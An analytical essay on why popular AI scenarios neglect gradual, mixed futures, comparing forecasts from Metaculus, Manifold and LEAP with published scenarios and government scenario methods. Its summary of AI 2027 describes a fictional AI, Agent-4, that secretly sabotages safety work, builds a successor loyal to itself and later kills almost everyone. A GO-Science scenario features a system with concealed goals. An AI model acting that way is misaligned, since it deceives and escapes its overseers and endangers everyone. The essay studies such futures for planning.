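# Gradual and Mixed AI Futures: Why Few Scenarios Depict Them, and How to Write and Judge One

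## What intermediate AI futures are, and what scenarios usually show instead

In an intermediate AI future, artificial intelligence changes much about how people live and work, but civilisation stays recognisable, and people still run governments, firms, schools and courts. The results are mixed, with some people doing well out of the change and others doing badly. In the most widely read stories about advanced AI, by contrast, machines either wipe out humanity or help to cure most diseases and end poverty within a decade or so.

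"Intermediate" describes how the world turns out, not how capable the AI is. Any intermediate future that begins now, in December 2026, starts with strong AI. The best systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and more than a billion people use it.

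### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states how probable an outcome is by a given date. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, and its author need not think it likely. Readers easily mistake one for the other. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might overtake the best humans at every mental task by the end of 2027. The year in the title was their modal year, the single year they thought most likely, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were later, at 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. A median falls later than the mode when a forecaster spreads a lot of probability thinly over distant years. The press mostly missed this difference.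 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) objected that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had all implied confidence in 2027.

Adding detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that he and his coauthors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their fictional AI ends up with. They included them anyway because a definite guess gives other people something to dispute or build on.

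Choosing the likeliest event at every step does not solve the problem. Lifland's example is a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chooses the likelier outcome leaves it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three (1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67). The resulting story is too calm even though each month looks reasonable, and writers of intermediate futures are more likely than most to make this mistake.

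Some scenarios make no claim about how likely they are. The same group's next work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is explicitly a recommendation for what governments should do.

### Capability and diffusion

Capability is what AI systems can do when someone tests them, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and governments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who see AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will unfold over decades under human control, break the path between the two into steps. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, lists four:

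- invention, such as a new way to train a model;
- innovation, when developers build a product around it;
- adoption, when people and firms choose to use that product;
- diffusion proper, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit it.

Each step depends on the ones before it, but the early steps also need feedback from the later ones, and that feedback takes time. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars have had to learn on real roads, which has taken about two decades. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

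Even measuring diffusion is difficult, because a count of users and a count of hours can support opposite accounts of the same year. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The measurement problem remains even though use has grown a great deal since then.

Programming, where AI has spread fastest, shows a similar gap between use and effect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90% of the programming behind the products of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Some months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's central estimate that AI made software engineers at such companies about twice as fast. Anthropic's own staff estimated that it made them four times as fast. A study by the evaluation group METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times,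 though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. AI can write 90% of the code without making the work ten times faster, since people still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

### Extinction or abundance

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. By March 2027 its AI can outdo the best human programmers, and by September a model named Agent-4 does AI research better than any person. Agent-4 has also developed its own aims, and OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work. In October someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then has to choose between continuing with Agent-4 and returning to an older, weaker model, while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

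In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, officials come to depend on the successor's advice, and robot factories multiply. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that serves neither country. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to designs whose reasoning humans can read. In April 2028 it builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, and this one obeys the committee. By 2029 the world has fusion power and cures for many diseases, and basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Settlers soon leave for the rest of the solar system. Wealth inequality soars, and the ending leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power.

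The authors thought the race ending more likely. Lifland told Filan that they added the slowdown ending partly to show what success might involve and partly to avoid looking overconfident. They also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not make one seem realistic. So the slowdown ending depends, by their own account, on a good deal of luck. A blurb for a later interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the two outcomes as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. "Abundance" is a fair name for the slowdown ending only if one considers living standards and ignores who is in charge.

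*AI 2027* includes an intermediate period, but its authors expect it to be short. In the scenario's late 2026, junior programmers struggle to find work, people who can manage teams of AIs prosper, and 10,000 protesters gather in Washington. When the authors graded their scenario in mid-2026, they found that the real world had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace. That is a good record for the near-term part of the story, but it offers much less support for the endings, because the authors regarded their forecast through 2026 as far better grounded than anything after it.

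*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is the best-known essay on abundance. Amodei assumed that "powerful AI" would arrive, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. Amodei asked what the next five to ten years might bring if everything went right. For biology, the answer was 50 to 100 years' worth of ordinary progress, including treatments or preventives for nearly all natural infectious diseases, perhaps a 95% fall in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. For poor countries, Amodei described a "dream scenario" of 20% economic growth a year.

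This is an openly conditional exercise, and Amodei describes what could slow it down. Cells and animals take time to grow, clinical trials take time to run, laws constrain what anyone may do, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as technologies that worked but that regulation or misplaced fear held back. Narayanan and Kapoor point to much the same obstacles but expect them to last for decades, while Amodei expects AI to make it possible to get around many of them within years. Amodei was much less hopeful about peace and democracy, seeing no strong reason to think AI would favor either, and covered the dangers in a separate essay in January 2026.

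Two widely read works are not enough to establish what scenarios generally contain, and there are counterexamples. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five core scenarios with ten endings between them. The scenarios are built from two variables, one of which is whether AI research speeds itself up or reaches a plateau and gives way to narrower, specialised systems. But a scenario can be slow without being intermediate. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to hold superintelligence back until 2040, yet only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

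### Five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, covers a wider range of futures than *AI 2027*, which appeared two years later. It borrows its format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard certain computing problems are. The AI version sorts futures by whether AI fizzles and, if it does not, whether civilisation recognisably continues.

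| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Yes | Progress runs out of steam. AI still matters, but it disappoints, much as nuclear power did. |
| Futurama | No | Yes | AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one. It remains a tool, and on the whole people gain a great deal. |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | The technology is similar, but surveillance grows, many people lose their jobs and a tiny elite gets rich. |
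| Singularia | No | No | AIs improve themselves without human help and treat people as benevolent gods might. |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | AIs of similar power are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out. |

AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia are intermediate futures. *AI 2027* and *Machines of Loving Grace* mostly concern the other two, Singularia and Paperclipalypse, although *Machines of Loving Grace* describes AI that is much less self-sufficient than Singularia's machines.

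Aaronson and Barak deliberately chose extreme cases. They gave no probabilities, and they allowed that the real future might mix their worlds or move from one to another. Impagliazzo's worlds excluded each other because each rested on a mathematical conjecture that is either true or false. What AI does to the world depends on laws and institutions too, so its possible futures can't be separated as cleanly. Aaronson and Barak also noted that the same future might be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, just as people disagree today about whether industrial capitalism has been a triumph. A writer who wants a mixed future will usually have to put both in the same story. A commenter on the post pointed out that none of the five worlds changes dramatically and fairly fast in ways so mixed that the overall verdict is a matter of opinion.

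The map also gives a practical reason to care about intermediate futures. Aaronson and Barak argued that ordinary regulation matters most in Futurama, where it can keep the world from sliding into AI-Dystopia. It would be unnecessary in Singularia, and in Paperclipalypse anything short of a worldwide, militarily enforced shutdown might be futile, so one might concentrate on the other worlds however likely Paperclipalypse is. That conclusion is open to dispute, since *AI 2040* is a detailed attempt to show how two governments could prevent catastrophe by treaty. If such a plan could work, the extreme futures would deserve attention too.

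In 2023, Aaronson and Barak included proving hard theorems in their description of Futurama, but AI can now do that. A fizzle that began in 2027 would therefore leave the world with far more capable machines than the fizzle they had in mind, and finding uses for those machines would still take decades.

### Three kinds of intermediate future

In a future of slow diffusion, AI may keep improving, but its use spreads unevenly and the results are mixed. For example, one hospital might reorganise around the new tools while another cannot adopt them because its insurers will not accept them. Futurama is the closest of the five worlds, but its benefits clearly outweigh its harms, which slow diffusion does not guarantee.

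A plateau is a long period in which capability improves little, and a bust is a collapse of investment. Either can happen without the other. Investors may lose patience while research continues to advance, or companies may earn enough from their existing systems to prevent a bust during a plateau. Diffusion can continue through both. AI-Fizzle is mainly a plateau. Aaronson and Barak suggested that it could happen if making AI better and more reliable became so expensive that people remained cheaper for most jobs, and they wondered whether politics might also cause it.

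Slow erosion is serious harm that accumulates in small steps, with no single decisive event. Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia comes closest, but it describes an outcome, which could result from slow erosion or from an overnight coup. One of the losses they list is people's ability to refuse or subvert orders, which has long been a check on oppression. Suppose a government replaces its clerks with AI, then its police analysts, then some of its soldiers, each time for sound budgetary reasons. After twenty years, there may be few people left in a position to refuse, even though nobody voted to remove that check.

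"Gradual" describes only how fast a change comes, and the change may be good or bad. A "mundane" change can still be large. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Of the five worlds, Futurama is the most ordinary-feeling one in which AI succeeds, and it involves a change as large as the industrial revolution.

An extreme future can also include a calm period. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, most people see about two years of growth, new medicines and generous payments to those who lose their jobs, and they trust the AIs more with each week that passes without a betrayal. Someone living through that period could reasonably mistake it for a lasting and fairly successful intermediate future. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the real intermediate period to be brief because they think AI will soon automate AI research, after which capability would rise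 too fast for slow adoption to hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research can escape the slow pace of the rest of the world in this way.

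## How to compare forecasters' probabilities with the futures that scenarios depict

Whether writers neglect intermediate futures is partly a matter of counting. One needs the probability that forecasters give to such futures, and the share of published scenarios that end in one. The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose a few outcome categories that between them cover every future, and decide in advance what to do with borderline cases.
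2. Find forecasts that use those categories or translate easily into them.
3. Write down a list of scenarios before sorting any of them, then put each in a category according to how it ends.
4. Compare the shares, and see whether the difference survives other reasonable choices in the first three steps.

The list has to come before the sorting because people remember the scenarios that fit their thesis.

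### Probabilities for the five worlds

Aaronson and Barak's five worlds are convenient categories because forecasters have already assigned them probabilities. The question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and closes at the end of 2049. In mid-2025, the combined forecast of 230 users was 27.1% for Futurama, 24.7% for AI-Dystopia, 20% for Singularia, 16.5% for Paperclipalypse and 11.8% for AI-Fizzle. The three intermediate worlds, Futurama, AI-Dystopia and AI-Fizzle, together received about 64%.

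The figures had changed only a little by the time 245 people had taken part. Metaculus then showed Futurama at 30.6%, AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19% in one reading, and 29.9%, 26.3% and 18.3% in another. AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse shared the remaining quarter or so. Neither can have been above Singularia, because the other three were the leading answers, so the intermediate total was somewhere between 62% and 75%.

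Manifold, where people bet play money, has two markets on the same five worlds, and both run to 2150. In *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, Singularia led with 38%. The other market is *Which AI future will we get?*, and its probabilities have swung widely as more traders joined.

| Source | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse | Intermediate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
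| Metaculus, 230 forecasters | 11.8% | 27.1% | 24.7% | 20% | 16.5% | 64% |
| Manifold, first market, 77 traders | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% | 55% |
| Manifold, second market, 44 traders | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% | 54% |
| Manifold, second market, 55 traders | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% | 57% |
| Manifold, second market, 69 traders | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% | 51% |

In the second market, Futurama's probability doubled and Paperclipalypse's went from 22% to 9% to 30%, but the combined probability of the intermediate worlds stayed between 51% and 57%. That total seems much more stable than the probability of any single world. Both markets are weak evidence, though, because no trader can expect to collect in 2150. The second market's creator also calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, and plans to consult the market's own probabilities when deciding which answer was right.

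The different end dates may explain part of the gap between the two sites. Someone who expects thirty years of Futurama followed by Singularia should answer "Futurama" on Metaculus and "Singularia" on Manifold. One trader in the first market made roughly this argument, calling Futurama overrated because it is hard to imagine everyone no longer pushing towards superintelligence. The sites also have different users, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the extra century.

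People also tend to give an outcome more probability when a question splits it into several parts. The description of another Manifold market includes a warning to traders about this bias. Three of the five worlds are intermediate and two are extreme, which may have raised the intermediate total. A separate question asking only whether civilisation will recognisably continue would be a good check on this.

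The 64% is not the chance of a quiet future, because AI disappoints only in AI-Fizzle, which Metaculus users gave 11.8%. The categories also differ in breadth. "Civilisation recognisably continues" covers everything from AI that changes the world about as much as nuclear power did to AI that changes it as much as the industrial revolution did, while Paperclipalypse is a single kind of ending.

### How large a change experts expect

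The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. Its panellists include AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts. In spring 2026 the institute asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their impact. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

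Experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That leaves 30% for level 7 and below. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

Levels 8 and below are clearly intermediate, and level 10 is clearly extreme. Level 9 could count as either, since farming changed how nearly everyone lived but took thousands of years to do it. The intermediate share is 65% if level 9 counts as extreme and 89% if it does not. The first figure nearly matches the Metaculus total, but this is partly coincidence. The scale measures only the size of the change, so Singularia and Paperclipalypse would both be level 10. It also stops at 2040, and the median expert's date for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2050.

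Panellists' estimates have been rising. The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those they had given nine months earlier. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought the most likely level was 8, about as important as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

Two later LEAP surveys help to check the extremes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that by 2050 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Metaculus users gave 16.5% to Paperclipalypse by about the same date, even though extinction is far worse than the catastrophe in the LEAP question. Estimates for the worst futures evidently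 vary a great deal between groups of forecasters. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. An intermediate future could easily include several such events.

At the other extreme, Amodei's essay on abundance, at its most hopeful, had people living to about 150 and poor countries growing by 20% a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median LEAP expert expects less, even if progress is rapid. American life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100, up from 79 in 2023, and emerging economies would grow by about 6% a year in 2050, roughly their rate in the 2000s. The same expert gives a one-in-ten chance that this growth will be 11% or more. Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall by about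 80%. These gains would be enormous by ordinary standards, but they are still intermediate. Panellists expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat however fast AI improved.

### What LEAP's three progress scenarios measure

LEAP's best-known figures come from its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by Murphy and colleagues (2025). The vast majority of forecasts in it fell far short of the warnings of imminent superintelligence from the heads of AI companies. One question described three states of AI capability at the end of 2030:

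- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can unload a dishwasher, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people.
- Moderate progress: AI is a good collaborator. It handles almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
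- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

Experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, leaving about half for moderate. The institute at first presented these figures as probabilities, but the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

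Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average expected share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, while the most likely share is 10%. Either would be a reasonable answer to the question, but neither matches the panellist's 20% probability of rapid progress. The institute has since corrected the wording in the report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the design, saying that asking people to predict the panel's verdict makes it possible to reward accurate answers.

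Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious for the bottom of a range, because respondents who expected little or no further progress had no scenario that matched their view and might raise their estimates toward the slow one. Murphy replied that "best match" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If some people already thought so in 2025, anyone writing about a plateau that starts in 2027 should begin from what AI can do by then, not from LEAP's slow scenario.

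Wording can have much larger effects than this. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every *occupation* instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap.

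The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that mixed expectations are not new. About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Sorting respondents like these into optimists and doomers by their single most likely outcome leaves out most of what they believe.

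### Rapid progress with moderate effects

LEAP's three scenarios describe AI's capability, and a world with very capable AI can still be intermediate. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked what each level of progress would do to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%, though this question too was about which scenario a panel of experts would choose.

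The economists' median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year, both for the late 2020s and for the late 2040s. Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. Karger and colleagues then asked them to assume rapid progress:

| Economists' median forecast | All things considered | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
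| Share of adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% | 55% |

They also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth by 2050 if progress is rapid, up from 71% in 2023. All of this has precedents. America grew faster than 3.5% a year for two decades after the Second World War, and fewer adults were in the labor force before women entered it in large numbers.

Going by these medians, an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast for the 2040s by only one percentage point. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. People who work on AI expected faster growth, with a median forecast of 5.3% in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. That rate would be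 extraordinary for a rich country, but would not by itself make civilisation unrecognisable.

Medians make the future look calmer than forecasters think it will be, for much the same reason that choosing the most likely event each month makes a story too calm. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for rapid progress, they found about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force by 2050, which the table above does not show. The economists were also not a random sample, because most of those invited did not take part. However, weighting the answers by experience and region barely changed the growth forecasts.

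There is also good reason to doubt forecasters' predictions about AI capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

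People who expected an intermediate future because they thought AI would improve slowly should consider it much less likely after 18 months of surprising test results. The economists mostly gave other reasons, above all that new technologies take decades to spread, and the test results provide little evidence about how quickly AI will spread.

### Sorting a sample of scenarios

The sample below has ten works. Six are stories, essays or papers by individuals or small groups, which make seven entries because *AI 2027* has two endings. The other four are sets of scenarios for planners. The sample excludes *Five Worlds of AI*, because the categories come from it, and LEAP's three scenarios, because they describe AI capability rather than how the world turns out.

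| Scenario | Closest of the five worlds | Intermediate? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Paperclipalypse | No |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Singularia, with a small committee in charge | No |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Between Futurama and Singularia | Arguable |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Between Futurama and Singularia | Arguable |
| *Situational Awareness* (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) | Singularia or Paperclipalypse | No |
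| *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) | AI-Dystopia at first, then close to Paperclipalypse | Arguable |
| *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* | Paperclipalypse in every case | No |
| CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* | Several, including a plateau | Some |
| UK Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030 | Several, including one where AI disappoints | Some |
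| *AI Pathways* | Futurama | Yes |
| *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* | None; it describes emergencies | Does not fit |

Several of these choices need explaining. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that superintelligence could arrive by about 2030 and leaves open whether people will keep control of it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. In some of them, a government, an institution or a single person deliberately uses AI to do the killing. Strictly speaking, these cases belong to none of the five worlds, because Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse is about AIs that no longer need humanity. Manifold's shorter label, "AI causes our extinction or similar", does cover them.

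*Gradual Disempowerment* is the hardest to classify. In it, people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state until they cannot get it back. It would count as intermediate if the story stopped in 2050 and as extreme if it ran to 2150. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such a decline could go on for years or decades and then break off in a revolution that seems to come out of nowhere, in which case neither the smooth path nor its ending would be a safe guide. A slow story can also end as badly as a fast one. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov describes a Manifold market on how AI would kill everyone if it did, where traders' leading answer was a "slow squeeze" on resources. Scenarios are best sorted by how they end, with their pace recorded separately.

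None of the seven stand-alone entries is intermediate on a strict reading, and three are on a generous one. If writers had picked their endings at random using the Metaculus probabilities, the chance of no intermediate endings among seven would be less than one in a thousand (0.36⁷ ≈ 0.0008), and the chance of three or fewer would be about one in five. The gap is therefore very large or fairly modest depending on how three borderline works are classified, and anyone who publishes a count like this should publish the borderline decisions with it. The calculation is rough because it treats the endings as independent, while the two endings of *AI 2027* come from the same authors and were meant to contrast.

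Three of the four planning sets, by contrast, include at least one intermediate future. *AI Pathways*, from the Foresight Institute, has only intermediate futures. AI remains a tool in one, and in the other many groups develop it, with defenses built in from the start. The set without an intermediate future is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which covers loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. It varies each kind of crisis in three ways, including whether anyone intended it and whether a person had to approve the decisive action. A country might go through several of these crises and still be quite recognizable.

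Counting the stand-alone works and the scenario sets together would hide the difference between them. CFG's set alone has ten endings, more than all the stand-alone works combined, so giving every ending equal weight would make the literature look far more balanced than what most people read. The stand-alone works were also chosen partly because they are well known. A long search through blogs and fiction would surely find intermediate stories, but few that officials or journalists have heard of.

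### Why the shares need not match

Even a perfect count would not show that writers have the balance wrong. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare AI scenarios to those defense planners use. Governments plan for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11, 2001 even if they think it unlikely, because being unprepared could do so much harm. On this view, a good scenario is plausible, consequential and demanding, and nobody has prepared for it properly. Plans made for hard cases often help in easier ones too. Critch writes only about extinction for a similar reason. People in policy debates keep asking how AI could possibly kill everyone, and the taxonomy is an answer.

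A set of scenarios chosen this way should contain more disasters than forecasters expect, just as fire drills are more common than fires. Sarma and colleagues go further and warn planners against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. Their warning is a fair objection to adding intermediate scenarios only because the 64% figure is high.

But some intermediate futures are grim, and some easily pass RAND's test. Metaculus users gave AI-Dystopia a probability of about one in four, higher than they gave Singularia or Paperclipalypse. The median LEAP expert sees roughly a one-in-four chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Such a future would clearly be consequential, and governments show little sign of having prepared for it. Yet *Gradual Disempowerment* is the only one of the seven stand-alone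 entries that describes anything like AI-Dystopia at length, and it treats that world as a stage on the way to something worse.

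## Why scenario exercises tend to leave out the middle

Scenario writers tend to leave out intermediate futures because of how they combine uncertainties, what they want the scenario for, what they believe about AI, and what they stand to gain by writing. Government offices and think tanks often build scenarios from a grid of possibilities, which can exclude the middle by design. Few of the best-known stories came from a grid, so their writers' purposes, beliefs and incentives matter more.

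### Method: two settings for each uncertainty

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) first wrote AI scenarios in 2023, after consulting more than 70 experts. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how the team did it:

1. They listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.
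2. For each of the five, they described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030.
3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that made no sense, which left 13.
4. Experts voted, and the team kept five that were diverse and interesting enough.
5. The team wrote a full story for each, putting back some of the detail they had removed.

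The five were Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI "Wild West", Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, and AI Disappoints.

GO-Science itself called the paired extremes "an unrealistically binary simplification", which it needed to reach a manageable number of combinations. If each of the five uncertainties could also take a middle value, there would be 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The paired extremes cover only 32 of these and leave out the 211 (87%) that have at least one middle value.

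Counting combinations doesn't show how likely they are. If each of the five uncertainties independently has a 50% chance of landing in the middle, the chance that all five land at an extreme is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and most of the time two or three will land in the middle. In reality the uncertainties are linked, which makes five extremes more likely. If all five always moved together, the chance would be 50%. The true figure is somewhere between 3% and 50%, but a team that starts with only the 32 extreme combinations is treating it as 100%.

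The last step restored some intermediate outcomes. GO-Science scored the finished scenarios from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, and 12 of the 25 scores were neither 1 nor 5. But the team added these intermediate scores to combinations it had already chosen for their extremes, and it never voted on a future that was moderate in every respect.

Adding a middle level might not have been enough to fix this, because people who vote for a diverse set tend to pick futures that are far apart, and a future in the center is close to all the others. Reserving one place for a "most likely" case before the vote would be safer. The same experts could also vote a second time on how probable each candidate is, which would take little extra effort.

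### What the 2026 update changed

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, kept the basic method but split job displacement from adoption, making six uncertainties, and defined each as a five-point scale. The scores for three of the six show how the new scenarios differ:

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, and AI has disrupted less than people expected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
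| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but cheap models that anyone can download have spread, and so has misuse | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | Progress has continued, people still take part in most tasks, and the economy is booming | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | Equally capable AI has replaced many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | AI beats experts at nearly all mental work, and the leading system has concealed goals | 5 | 4 | 5 |

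The scale is relative, so even a capability score of 1 means AI far better than that of mid-2026. Augmented Growth is the only scenario with entirely new themes, and GO-Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Across all six uncertainties, 16 of the 30 scores are neither 1 nor 5, only slightly more than in the first set.

GO-Science doesn't give likelihoods for its scenarios because, it argues, calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That is reasonable, but it leaves officials unable to tell whether to spend as much time on Take-Off as on Slow Burn.

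The update also lost the combination of very capable AI and low adoption, which is roughly what slow diffusion would look like. In the first set, Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use, but the team merged it into what became Take-Off, where adoption is 4. GO-Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely used, and that laws, organisations and culture could prevent this.

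Readers can check a set of scenarios for this kind of gap by comparing the uncertainties two at a time. If capability and adoption are either both high or both low in every scenario, the authors have assumed a link between them that the reader may not accept.

### The Centre for Future Generations' grid

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used a larger grid. Its team began with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They discarded the combinations they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

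CFG's *The future of AI* uses a simpler design with only two axes, the pace of AI progress and whether one dominant developer leads or several compete. Each of its five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) has two contrasting endings. The paired endings give more variety than one ending per scenario would, but they can also separate good and bad outcomes that might well occur together. In Plateau, for example, one ending is mostly pleasant and the other is full of cyberattacks.

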